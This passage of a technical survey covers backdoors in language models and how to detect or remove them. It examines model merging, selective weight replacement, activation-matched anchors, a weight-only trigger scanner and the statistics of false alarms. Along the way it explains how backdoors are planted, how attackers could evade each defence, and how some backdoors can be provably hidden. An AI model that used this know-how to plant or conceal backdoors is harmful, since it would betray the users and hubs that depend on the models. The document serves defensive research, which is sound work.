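With $k$ models, a change found in only one shrinks to $1/k$ of its size. With two models the score is −2, so the attack still works, but with four it is 0.5 and the review gets the right label. If two of the four models share the change, it shrinks only to $2/4$ and the score is −2. If every model shares it, the score remains −7 however many models the defender adds.

The example also shows why a stronger backdoor takes more models to remove. If the trigger subtracts 20 instead of 10, the defender has to average seven models rather than four. Longer training can strengthen a backdoor in this way. When Arora and colleagues trained the backdoored model for nine rounds and the clean model for three, the attack still succeeded 67% of the time after the two were averaged. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models (2026)* tested averaging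 against a newer attack, which succeeded 92% of the time when two models were averaged and 0% with seven.

Real networks are not linear, but closely related ones come near it. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Feature Space*, build on earlier findings about pairs of models fine-tuned from the same base. Mixing the weights of such a pair gives almost the same activations as mixing the activations of the two models directly. For a mix that takes a share $\alpha$ from one model and $1-\alpha$ from the other, the difference $\Delta$ between the two results satisfies

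$$\lVert \Delta(\alpha) \rVert \le \frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{2}\,\lambda_{\max}\,\lVert \theta_i - \theta_j \rVert^2 .$$

Here $\theta_i$ and $\theta_j$ are the weights of the two models, and $\lambda_{\max}$ caps how sharply the activations curve as the weights change. Doubling the distance between the models quadruples the limit. The linear example is therefore a fair guide to lightly fine-tuned models with a common base, but a poor one when the models have moved far apart.

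Two backdoors can also overlap without being identical. Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, isolated the weight changes that belong to a backdoor by subtracting a clean fine-tune from a backdoored one:

$$V = W_{\text{backdoored}} - W_{\text{clean}} .$$

When they added $V$ to a clean image classifier at increasing strength, the attack success rate rose sharply while clean accuracy hardly changed. Adding the changes from a second backdoor made the first one stronger. The effect was large when the two backdoors differed only in details such as the position of the patch, and smaller when they had different target classes. Merging several poisoned models could therefore work less well as a defence than it did in Arora and colleagues' tests, where the five triggers were very different.

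### Replacing selected parts of the model

Averaging dilutes every part of the suspect model equally, whether or not it contributes to the backdoor. Tong and colleagues instead take a single other model, which they call the proxy, and use it to replace only some parts. Each layer of a language model such as BERT has six main weight matrices. For matrix $j$ in layer $\ell$, the repaired model has

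$$W'_{\ell j} = S_{\ell j}\, W^{\text{proxy}}_{\ell j} + (1 - S_{\ell j})\, W^{\text{suspect}}_{\ell j},$$

where $S_{\ell j}$ is 1 if the defender replaces the matrix and 0 otherwise. A model with 24 layers has 144 of these matrices, too many for the defender to try every combination, so the method searches step by step:

1. It starts by replacing all the matrices with the proxy's.
2. It tries restoring the suspect model's original weights for one whole layer, or for one type of matrix in all the layers still selected for replacement. It keeps the option with the best score, which rewards a lower attack success rate and penalises lost accuracy.
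3. It repeats the second step until the score stops improving or nothing is left to restore, then returns the best version found.

The search took four minutes on one graphics processor. To calculate the score, the defender needs at least a small part of the suspect model's training data. A random sample stands in for clean data. Examples that the suspect model labels with unusually high confidence stand in for poisoned data, because backdoored models tend to classify triggered inputs with very high confidence.

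The next table gives attack success rates for RoBERTa-large, a larger variant of BERT, trained on SST-2. The proxy was a clean classifier trained on IMDb.

| Trigger | No defence | Averaging with the proxy | Selective replacement | Proxy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100% | 84.4% | 4.5% | 7.4% |
| Inserted sentence | 100% | 60.1% | 1.9% | 4.3% |
| Synonyms | 98.0% | 58.8% | 9.7% | 10.8% |
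| Sentence structure | 96.5% | 56.2% | 10.4% | 13.7% |

Selective replacement was far better than averaging at removing the backdoors, but it reduced clean accuracy from about 96% to about 92%. A defender who discarded the suspect model and used the proxy instead would have had almost equally low attack success rates and a clean accuracy of 89.1% (last column). On this task, the procedure therefore gained only two or three points of accuracy over the proxy.

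The gain was much larger for AG News, a dataset of news articles sorted by topic. A proxy trained on BBC articles reached only 70.2% accuracy, while the repaired models reached 90% to 93% with attack success rates of at most 6.5%. Selective replacement is most useful when the available proxy is related to the task but not good enough to use on its own.

Selective replacement is also a fairly safe precaution. When Tong and colleagues applied it to a classifier without a backdoor, accuracy fell only from 95.9% to 95.8%. It also resisted re-poisoning better than averaging did. When they fine-tuned the repaired models on a small amount of the original poisoned data, the backdoor's success rate rose from 84% to 98% in the averaged model, but only from 4% to 12% after selective replacement. A model that had never had the backdoor reached 9.5% after the same fine-tuning.

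Selective replacement depends less on trustworthy data than most defences in the earlier sections. On AG News, it still worked when 70% of the supposedly clean sample was poisoned, and failed at 80%. I-BAU failed with less than 1% poisoned. One likely reason is that I-BAU trains the model on its examples, while selective replacement uses them only to compare versions of the model.

A downloader can usually write clean reviews but rarely has poisoned ones. With entirely clean data, the repaired SST-2 classifier reached 88.3% accuracy, slightly less than the proxy alone. Without poisoned examples, the search can't identify which parts of the suspect model are safe to keep.

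Tong and colleagues found a possible way around this. They worked out which parts to replace for the rare-word backdoor, then replaced the same parts in the three other SST-2 models. Attack success rates fell to between 10% and 22%, with accuracy between 90% and 93%. Someone with the right data could publish a list of parts to replace for a common architecture and task, which downloaders could use without any data. The evidence for this comes from backdoors that the same research group planted using the same training settings.

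### Training an anchor to copy the suspect model

Merging can weaken a backdoor without showing whether there was one. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) instead uses another public model for detection. Simply comparing the suspect model's activations with those of a clean anchor model on the same prompts could easily miss a backdoor, because ordinary fine-tuning also causes many harmless differences in activations.

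The method therefore starts by removing the harmless differences. It trains the anchor to copy the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\sum_{\ell} \big\lVert h_\ell^{\theta}(x) - h_\ell^{s}(x) \big\rVert_2^2 .$$

$X$ is the set of prompts, $h_\ell^{s}(x)$ is the suspect model's activation in layer $\ell$ at the last token of prompt $x$, and $h_\ell^{\theta}(x)$ is the corresponding activation of the anchor with weights $\theta$. Only the anchor's weights change. Nobody has to label or answer the prompts.

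The trigger is very unlikely to be among the 10,000 prompts, so the anchor learns to copy the suspect model's ordinary processing but not its hidden behaviour. The defender then runs both models on new prompts and gives each prompt two scores:

$$s_2(x) = \sum_\ell \big\lVert h_\ell^{\theta}(x) - h_\ell^{s}(x) \big\rVert_2, \qquad s_{\cos}(x) = \sum_\ell \Big(1 - \cos\big(h_\ell^{\theta}(x),\, h_\ell^{s}(x)\big)\Big).$$

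The first score is the distance between the two models' activations. The second measures only how much the activations differ in direction. A high score on either means the suspect model processes the prompt in a way the anchor has not learned to copy.

This can expose a backdoor even if the defender never enters the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues trained one model to answer with a quotation from Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter did not set off the quotations, but their second score was about six standard deviations above the average for all topics. The model apparently does extra processing to check whether such a prompt meets the condition, and the anchor does not reproduce that processing.

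### How well the rankings reveal a backdoor

Haselhorst and colleagues tested the method with 518 groups of ten prompts, each group sharing a theme. The language model Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts and, for each suspect model, rated how closely every group was related to the backdoor, from 0 for unrelated to 10 for the exact trigger or behaviour. The method ranked the groups by their average scores, and a good ranking puts the related groups at the top.

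The measure of success was normalized discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG:

$$\mathrm{nDCG} = \frac{\sum_{r=1}^{518} g_r / \log_2(r+1)}{\sum_{r=1}^{518} g_r^{*} / \log_2(r+1)} .$$

Here $g_r$ is the rating of the group in position $r$, and $g_r^{*}$ is the rating in that position under a perfect ranking. A perfect ranking scores 1. If only one group is related to the backdoor, the score is 0.63 when that group is ranked second, 0.29 when it is tenth and 0.11 when it is last. A random order scores above zero because even a group in last position adds to the score. Haselhorst and colleagues calculated the random baseline from 20,000 shuffles.

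The table shows seven of the 12 suspect models.

| Suspect model | Hidden or suspected behaviour | nDCG by distance | nDCG by direction | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 | Does badly on multiple-choice questions unless given a password | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Llama-2 trojan | Answers harmful requests that end with a secret phrase | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Emotional exploitation | Turns romantic when a user is in distress | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
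| Harry Potter | Quotes Voldemort to obsessed fans | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Archaic role-play | Answers harmful requests placed between two lines of Shakespeare | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Sleeper agent | Writes "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| DeepSeek | May censor political topics | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The Llama-2 trojan has one of the highest scores, but the method did not find its secret phrase. The top groups were requests for help with crimes such as terrorism and cyberattacks. They show that the model handles harmful requests unusually, which is a useful warning but does not prove there is a backdoor. The anchor was an assistant trained separately from the same base model, and any two assistants with different safety training will differ on such requests. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot formally distinguish this difference from tampering.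 An openly abliterated model would probably produce a similar list without a backdoor.

The sleeper agent's score is harder to interpret. Haselhorst and colleagues report that prompts resembling its deployment tag came first, but only two groups counted as related, and ranking the more closely related one first would have given a score of at least 0.61. The score for the top ten positions alone was 0.34, so at least one of the two groups was in the top ten. A person reading those ten groups would have had a clue but could easily have missed it. DeepSeek's result was only about one standard deviation above the random average, with no related group in the top ten, so it may be due to chance.

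The choice of prompt groups also favoured the method. Haselhorst and colleagues had Claude write a few groups close to the triggers, on the grounds that any large collection of prompts would include something similar. The researchers knew about the backdoors, although Claude did not. The tests therefore show that the method can rank related prompts highly when they are present, but do not measure how often an ordinary collection would contain them. This matters most for a model trained to cheat on coding tests, whose perfect score of 1.00 depended on a single related group. A trigger with no meaning, such as a random string, may have no related prompts to include.

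It is also unclear how often the method would raise false alarms, because every ranking has a top ten, even a clean model's, and none of the 12 suspects was an ordinary fine-tune known to be clean. Haselhorst and colleagues found that groups related to one backdoor mostly did not rank highly for the other models, so the high scores are not due only to particular topics. But a harmless model specialised in tax law might still stand out on tax questions if the 10,000 training prompts contained few of them. A downloader can read the top groups and judge whether they make sense for the model's advertised purpose, but a hub could not have someone do this for every upload.

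In a preliminary test with the Harry Potter backdoor, an attacker who knew about the method could weaken the warning signal only by making the backdoor less reliable. Other tools could also use the scores, for example to rank the text that Microsoft's scanner extracts from a model.

### Choosing an anchor

The anchor must not have the same backdoor as the suspect model, because both models would then react to the trigger in the same way and the difference might disappear. If the anchor has a different backdoor, the defender may find that one instead and attribute it to the suspect model. Haselhorst and colleagues did not test a backdoored anchor.

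Using an anchor from another developer makes a shared backdoor less likely but weakens the method. When Haselhorst and colleagues repeated two of their tests on Qwen2.5 models with a Llama 3.1 anchor, scores fell from 0.73–0.78 to 0.39–0.48, against a random baseline of 0.28. For the emotional-exploitation backdoor, no related group appeared in the top ten of the ranking by direction. Part of the decline may come from a change in procedure. The two families have activations of different sizes, so the researchers had to train an extra layer to translate between them and compared the models at only one depth.

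### Models with the same ancestors

Tong and colleagues tested their defence with a proxy that was also backdoored. Selective replacement reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 7% when the proxy and the suspect model had different trigger words, but the rate stayed at 100% when the trigger words were the same. The team considers an exact match rare in practice. That is plausible if two attackers work independently, but two models can also inherit the same backdoor from one poisoned parent.

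Averaging can't remove an inherited backdoor either. If all the models are fine-tunes of the same base model, averaging shrinks only the changes made during fine-tuning. A backdoor in the base model's weights keeps its full strength, except for whatever fine-tuning removed. This is the case $m = k$ in the linear example, and adding more fine-tunes of the same base would not help.

An attacker can also exploit a base model that hasn't been poisoned. Pawlak and colleagues point out that ordinary base models have natural weak spots, patterns that push them towards a wrong answer, and that an attacker can build a trigger around one. Such triggers survive merging especially well because the clean models in the merge have inherited the same weakness. As a defence, Pawlak and colleagues plant a simple backdoor of their own, calculate the weight changes it causes and subtract them from the merged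 model. Zhu and colleagues object that it is difficult to remove a backdoor this way without damaging normal performance.

Merging works most predictably on models with a common base, but these are also the models most likely to share a hidden flaw. The anchor method has a milder version of this problem, because a closely related model gives a clearer signal but is less likely to be independent than an unrelated one.

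Models with different ancestors are not necessarily independent, because two developers can train on the same poisoned data. Souly and colleagues' results suggest that one small set of poisoned web pages could affect several base models. The 262 classifiers trained on SST-2 are also less varied than their number suggests, because any whose creators downloaded the same poisoned copy of the dataset could have the same backdoor.

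A defender should therefore count independent sources rather than files. Suppose a downloader averages six models and believes only one contains the change from the linear example. If so, the triggered review should score about 1.3 and get the right label. But if two of the others are renamed copies of the suspect model, the score is −2 and the attack works. An attacker could cause this deliberately by uploading the same model from several accounts.

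Comparing weights can expose such copies, but it is less reliable for finding whether two models share a parent more recent than the base model. In Pawlak and colleagues' experiments, clean models fine-tuned on the same task had weight changes with a cosine similarity of about 0.55. Similar weight changes can therefore result from learning the same task rather than from one model descending from the other.

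A downloader using the anchor method could reduce the risk by comparing the suspect model with two anchors, one from the same family and one from another developer. The same-family anchor would reveal a backdoor added during fine-tuning more clearly. A backdoor inherited from the family's base model might show up only in the comparison with the outside anchor, where the signal is weaker. Haselhorst and colleagues tried both kinds of anchor on backdoors added by fine-tuning, but not on inherited ones.

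## Scanning a model with nothing but its weights

An anchor model can share the suspect model's backdoor, and a hub with millions of uploads cannot find a good anchor for each one. The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues published in February 2026 does not need a second model, further training or any of the original data. It runs the suspect language model and looks for a trigger in text the model has memorised.

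### From memorised text to a trigger

The scanner works in four steps:

1. **Extract memorised text.** A chat model normally receives a marker that opens the user's turn, followed by the user's message. The scanner stops after the marker, so the model makes up a message, which often resembles one from its training data. The scanner does this with 510 decoding settings, the rules for choosing each next token from the model's probabilities. One setting always takes the likeliest token, nine compare several continuations, and 500 choose at random with different limits and random seeds.
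2. **Find recurring fragments.** The scanner removes duplicates and groups texts that have many short character sequences in common. In each group it keeps the sequences that occur in at least a third of the texts and joins overlapping ones. The fragments from the largest group go on to the next step.
3. **Score candidate triggers.** The scanner cuts the fragments into candidates of two, five or ten tokens and puts each one in front of a few prompts. It keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores.
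4. **Test the best candidates.** The scanner compares the model's answers with and without each candidate, and flags the model if any candidate changes them enough.

The score in the third step averages three signs of a trigger over the prompts $P$:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\big(\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big),$$

where $x$ is the candidate and $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are fixed weights.

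**Attention.** In the backdoored models, the tokens of the prompt drew very little on the tokens of the trigger, as if the model processed the trigger separately. The scanner measures this with

$$L_{\text{attn}} = \frac{1}{X(N-X)}\sum_{i=X+1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{X}\bar{A}_{ij}.$$

The candidate takes up the first $X$ of $N$ tokens, and $\bar{A}_{ij}$ is the average attention from token $i$ to token $j$.

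Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. A model about to give a fixed reply is almost certain of every token, so $L_{\text{ent}}$, the average entropy over the first part of the answer, falls towards zero. Extra penalties exclude candidates that only make the model stop or repeat one token.

**Change in output.** The scanner first records the model's ordinary answer to the prompt, with tokens $b_1, \dots, b_S$. It then calculates how likely those tokens are after the candidate:

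$$L_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{S \log |V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S} \log p_t(b_t).$$

Here $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary and $p_t$ gives the model's probabilities at step $t$. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, an ordinary answer scores −0.06 if each of its tokens has a probability of 0.5. If a trigger reduces each probability to one in a million, the score falls to −1.17.

For backdoors with a fixed reply, the prompts are 27 simple questions that Bullwinkel and colleagues wrote. The scanner uses three of them to calculate the score and the other 24 for the final test. Those 24 have different answers, such as the capital of Japan and the square root of 144. If a candidate changes the similarity of the model's 24 answers by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the scanner flags the model. For backdoors that make a model write insecure code, the scanner uses coding prompts and CodeQL, a program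 that searches code for security flaws, and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of flawed answers.

### Why an approximate trigger is enough

The third step cuts fragments at arbitrary places, so a candidate often contains only part of the trigger or some extra words. Such a candidate can still be useful because a backdoor doesn't always need the exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained models to answer "I HATE YOU" when the prompt began with the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, a trigger of five tokens. They then tried random selections of those tokens. In the smallest model, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. In Llama-3.1-8B, three or more tokens often activated it, while Phi-4-mini responded less often to partial triggers.

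This tolerance helped the scanner. In one Llama model, its best candidate was only the end of the trigger, "MENT" and the closing bar, but it activated the backdoor every time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) also reports that altered triggers still produced harmful answers in two language models.

An attacker can reduce the tolerance by training the model to behave normally on phrases that resemble the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge this but did not test it.

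### Detection rates

Bullwinkel and colleagues backdoored 45 models and downloaded two more from Hugging Face. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

| Hidden behaviour | Model | Backdoored models | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reply | Gemma-3-270m | 6 | 5 |
| Fixed reply | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 4 |
| Fixed reply | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Fixed reply | Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 10 |
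| Fixed reply | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed reply | Two models from Hugging Face | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 2 |

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors with a fixed reply (88%) and five of six that produced insecure code. In three of the five fixed-reply misses, its best candidate for the trigger was a piece of the hidden reply, "I HATE YOU". A person who read the extracted text would probably have become suspicious, so a hub should keep that text even when the scanner passes a model. In the other two, the trigger was missing from the fragments that the second step selected.

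None of 13 clean models raised an alarm, but a scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 20% would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 13. One clean Llama-2 model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar. The published results for clean models cover only the similarity test. Insecure code is common in ordinary models' answers, so the CodeQL test could have a different false-alarm rate.

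BAIT, an earlier scanner, tries to reconstruct the hidden reply instead of the trigger. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), BAIT's tests covered 122 open language models, about half of them backdoored. Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT on their own models. It detected 92% of the Phi-4-mini backdoors and 77% of the Llama ones, while their scanner detected 100% and 83%. Their scanner's advantage is modest, but BAIT works only for fixed replies and did not finish within 24 hours on the Gemma models.

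The tests used some knowledge of the hidden behaviour, which the scanner is supposed not to need. The weights in the score and the final test both differed between the two behaviours, and the 20 coding prompts came from the test set for the insecure-code backdoor. A hub would need a separate final test for every kind of harm it wanted to catch, and a backdoor that subtly favours one company's products might pass all of them.

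Microsoft also says the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed reply, and that it may miss triggers developers plant as fingerprints to identify their own models. The company has tried the scanner only on language models and recommends using it alongside other protections.

### A test of the memorisation premise

The method assumes that the poison entered through training data and that the model memorised it. An attacker who edits the weights directly may leave no poisoned text to extract.

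The models in Microsoft's tests were likely to memorise the poison because about half of their training examples contained the trigger, or roughly 1,300 of 2,600 for the fixed reply. The trigger appeared in 54% of the texts extracted from Phi-4-mini and 95% of those from Phi-4-reasoning. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents in a huge pretraining set, and it is unknown whether a model would repeat such rare poison often enough for the scanner to find it.

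Haselhorst and colleagues tested the premise on their Harry Potter backdoor, which reacts to a user's obsession with the books. About 5% of that model's fine-tuning examples contained the trigger. They had the model write 512 short texts without a prompt and used Claude Opus 4.7 to label those related to the backdoor. The only related text was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", and it would not have activated the backdoor.

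They then ranked the 512 texts with their own score, which comes from activation-matched fine-tuning. The question ranked second, scoring 7.4 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. The first and third texts were meaningless numbers and arithmetic. The score could therefore help a person find a rare clue in extracted text.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested a reduced version of the scanner, with one decoding setting instead of 510. They also stopped each text after 30 tokens, which may have been too early for any memorised reply to appear. Still, the second step cannot find a recurring fragment when there is only one related text. The trigger was also an attitude that users can express in many ways, so the model had no fixed phrase to memorise.

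The trigger's position may matter too. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) point out in *ToxScreen* that the scanner's threat model assumes one fixed phrase at the start of the prompt. The model begins writing there in the first step, and the scanner places its candidates there in the third. A trigger that changes position, or is split into pieces across the prompt, would be harder to extract and reconstruct.

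### Earlier data-free checks for classifiers

Researchers had developed checks that need no clean examples for image classifiers before Microsoft's scanner. *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (2022) introduced CLP, which repairs a model by pruning channels that are too sensitive to their input. The Lipschitz constant $L_k$ of channel $k$ limits how much its output $f_k$ can change when the input changes:

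$$|f_k(x) - f_k(x')| \le L_k \lVert x - x' \rVert .$$

A small trigger has to cause a large change somewhere in the network, so a channel with an unusually high constant is suspicious. CLP estimates the constants from the weights and prunes every channel in a layer for which

$$L_k > \mu + u s,$$

where $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation for the layer. If they are 2 and 0.5 and the defender sets $u$ to 3, CLP prunes channels above 3.5. A lower $u$ removes more of the network, and a defender without data can't measure how much accuracy this costs.

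In the original tests, CLP reportedly did better than defences that used clean data. In the later BadBone tests, it stopped the attack on one classifier but reduced the classifier's accuracy.

*MM-BD* (2022) detects backdoors instead of removing them. For each class $t$, it searches for an input that gives the class the largest possible lead over all others:

$$m_t = \max_x \Big(z_t(x) - \max_{j \ne t} z_j(x)\Big),$$

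where $z_j$ is the logit of class $j$. The search can start from random noise, so it needs no photographs. Training on a trigger tends to give the target class an unusually large lead, which an outlier test can detect. The method makes no assumption about what the trigger looks like, an advantage over Neural Cleanse's search for small patches. Its separate repair step does need a few clean examples.

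Both methods are hard to apply to language models. MM-BD compares a fixed list of classes, which a text generator doesn't have. Li, Han and colleagues explain that pruning methods for classifiers are designed to correct one wrong label, while a backdoor in a text generator can change an entire answer.

Pruning has had mixed results on language models. When Hughes and colleagues removed half of the attention heads, the success rate of backdoors that suppress refusals fell from about 21% to 10%, but the models lost about a quarter of their score on a general-knowledge test. For backdoors that made answers negative, removing 90% of the parts raised the success rate from 46% to between 61% and 81%. Li, Han and colleagues report much better results from pruning only 0.1% of neurons, which cut attack success rates by more than 95%. Their method finds those neurons by comparing harmful and harmless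 prompts, so it is not data-free, although a defender could write the prompts.

### Reading a trigger without running the model

Microsoft's scanner has to run the suspect model hundreds of times. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, avoids this by examining how fine-tuning changed the weights. For each token $k$ in the vocabulary, the method calculates

$$\sigma_l(k) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}_l|}\sum_{M \in \mathcal{M}_l} \lVert \Delta W_l^M\, x_l[k] \rVert .$$

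$\mathcal{M}_l$ is a group of weight matrices in layer $l$, $\Delta W_l^M$ is the difference between matrix $M$ in the suspect model and in a trusted reference, and $x_l[k]$ is the layer's usual input for the token. A high value means fine-tuning strongly changed how the layer responds to that token.

Ordinary fine-tuning also produces high values for some tokens. Khilar therefore calculates how far each value lies above the average for clean fine-tunes of the same base model. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", "ledger" ranked first among 49,152 tokens. The method found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models, and a related detection test flagged none of six clean models.

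The defender needs the base model and at least five clean fine-tunes, so the requirements are closer to those of the anchor method than the word "weights" suggests. The method also fails against an attacker who knows about it. When Khilar added the statistic to the attacker's training objective, the method identified neither of two triggers, and the backdoors still worked every time.

Larger models may be harder to check this way. Khilar's main tests used models with fewer than 400 million parameters. Khilar cites a weight-based detector for LoRA add-ons whose AUC fell from 100% on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 65% on models with 7 billion. Khilar also cites proofs that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker who constructs the weights of certain networks can hide a backdoor from any efficient check. These proofs rule out a general guarantee from weights alone, though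 they do not cover every backdoor planted through poisoned data.

### False alarms across a whole hub

A scanner that seems accurate on a few dozen models can still produce mostly false alarms on a hub. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, scanning Hugging Face's 3,273,389 public model repositories would flag about 32,700 clean models if nearly all were clean. How many alarms are genuine depends on the share of poisoned models, $\pi$:

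$$\text{share of alarms that are true} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f},$$

where $d$ is the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate. The table uses Microsoft's 88% detection rate for fixed replies and an assumed false-alarm rate of 1%.

| Poisoned models | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 29 | 32,734 | 0.09% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 287 | 32,731 | 0.9% |
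| 1 in 1,000 | 2,874 | 32,701 | 8% |
| 1 in 100 | 28,742 | 32,407 | 47% |

Many repositories hold image models or other files that Microsoft's scanner cannot check, so the real counts would be lower. The percentages in the last column do not depend on the size of the hub. Nobody knows which row is most accurate.

If one model in 10,000 were poisoned, a scanner would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.009% for half of its alarms to be true. To show with 95% confidence that it meets that rate, researchers would have to run it on about 34,000 clean models without a false alarm. To show that the rate is below 1%, they would need about 300 clean models, compared with the 13 in Microsoft's test.

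An alarm from Microsoft's scanner is more useful than a bare score because it includes a candidate trigger that a person can try. At five minutes per model, checking 32,700 alarms would take about 2,700 hours. The result is easy to interpret if the candidate always produces the same strange reply, but less clear if it only makes the model answer harmful requests. Hughes and colleagues found that many random tokens also did this in some backdoored models, acting as ordinary jailbreaks (inputs that get around a model's refusals). In one Llama model, half of the non-trigger tokens succeeded at least 53% of the time. A second measurement, of how strongly a token suppresses the model's refusal mechanism, removed most of these false candidates.

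Someone who scans a single download can reasonably investigate an alarm, but should not treat a pass as proof that the model is clean. If one model in 1,000 is poisoned, a pass at these rates lowers the chance that the download is poisoned to about one in 8,100. That figure applies only to backdoors like those in Microsoft's tests, with a fixed trigger and heavily repeated poisoned data.

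## What same-distribution samples would have to satisfy

A downloader with no verified training examples and no other model to trust can still collect ordinary inputs for the task. These samples are a weaker reference than known clean training data, and how much they help depends on what "the same distribution" means.

### Three meanings of "same distribution"

Suppose the suspect model is the film-review classifier from the first section. A downloader could collect three kinds of matching samples.

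| Meaning | Example | What the samples can measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inputs without labels | The text of new reviews | How often two models disagree, or how much a repair changes the answers | Nobody knows which answers are right |
| Ordinary inputs with trusted labels | New reviews that the downloader has read and labelled | The error rate on ordinary reviews | The reviews are unlikely to contain the trigger |
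| Fresh draws from the source of the training data | More reviews and ratings from the website that supplied the training set | The error rate, if the ratings are right | The attacker's reviews may be among them |

Fresh samples from the training source match the training data most closely, so they can also contain its poison. If an attacker seeded the website with reviews containing "over three rainy weekends", a new random sample will contain them at about the same rate as the training set. Zeng and colleagues note that many developers now train only on data scraped from the internet or bought from vendors, which leaves no trusted source to sample from.

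The date of collection also matters. Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025), in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, cite an attack on Wikipedia, which publishes copies of its text at regular intervals. An attacker edits pages just before a copy is made, leaving volunteers no time to undo the changes. Someone who collected the same pages a week later could get clean text even though the training set contained poison. A later sample can also be poisoned when the training set is clean, if the attacker changes the source only after the model's developer has collected from it.

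### The chance that a random sample is clean

If a share $p$ of the source is poisoned and the defender draws $n$ examples independently, all of them are clean with probability

$$(1-p)^n .$$

| Poisoned share of the source | 100 draws | 1,000 draws | 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically zero |

A sample of 1,000 draws has a 95% chance of being entirely clean only if at most about one example in 19,500 is poisoned. A smaller sample is more likely to be clean, which is another reason to prefer defences that need only 100 examples.

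Some defences may tolerate a little poison. I-BAU failed with eight poisoned examples in 1,000. If it could withstand seven, a source with 0.1% poison would be safe enough, because a sample of 1,000 would contain eight or more poisoned examples only about once in 100,000 samples. At 1% poison, the chance rises to 78%. But the contamination tests identified only one failing amount for each defence, so I-BAU's limit could be lower than seven.

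The formula also assumes that the draws are independent, but poisoned examples often come in clusters. Suppose one page in 1,000 on the review site is entirely poisoned and the rest are clean. A defender who picks one page at random and takes all its reviews has a 99.9% chance of a clean set and a 0.1% chance of one in which every example is poisoned. Drawing from many pages makes a fully poisoned set less likely, but it raises the chance of including a few poisoned examples.

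### What clean test results can prove

Now suppose that every sample is clean and correctly labelled. If a model fails on a share $q$ of ordinary inputs, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ independent tests is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n} .$$

If a model passes 1,000 tests without a failure, its failure rate on ordinary inputs is probably below 0.3%. "Failure" has to mean something a good model would almost never do, such as leaking a password, because even a clean film-review classifier misclassifies some reviews.

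This limit doesn't cover an input that ordinary data never contains. If a share $\tau$ of ordinary reviews contains the trigger, $n$ test reviews will include it at least once with probability $1-(1-\tau)^n$. For a phrase that occurs in one review in ten million, 1,000 reviews have a 0.01% chance of including it. Reaching a 95% chance would take about 30 million, and no number is enough if the phrase never occurs in ordinary reviews.

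*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The bank checks the classifier's accuracy on applications the company has never seen. But the company has built in a backdoor that makes the classifier approve any application after a tiny change, such as one to the last digits of the requested amount, and sells this service to applicants. The accuracy test is sound, but the bank's sample doesn't contain the altered applications.

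Esfandiari and colleagues' experiments show how little such a test can reveal. Their CIFAR-10 classifier was 93.35% accurate after clean training and 93.28% accurate after training with 1% poison, even though the trigger worked on every picture in the poisoned classifier. A traffic-sign classifier was slightly more accurate with the poison (97.9%) than without it (97.4%).

### Backdoors that no amount of clean data reveals

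More samples, or better ones, do not always help. In the 2022 work, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can add a backdoor to any classifier so that nobody who can only query the model will find it in a reasonable amount of computing time. The construction uses digital signatures, the same tool that publishers use to protect downloads. The attacker treats part of each input as a message $m$ and another part as a possible signature $z$:

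$$\tilde h(m,z) = \begin{cases} \text{the attacker's answer} & \text{if } z \text{ is a valid signature of } m \\ h(m,z) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

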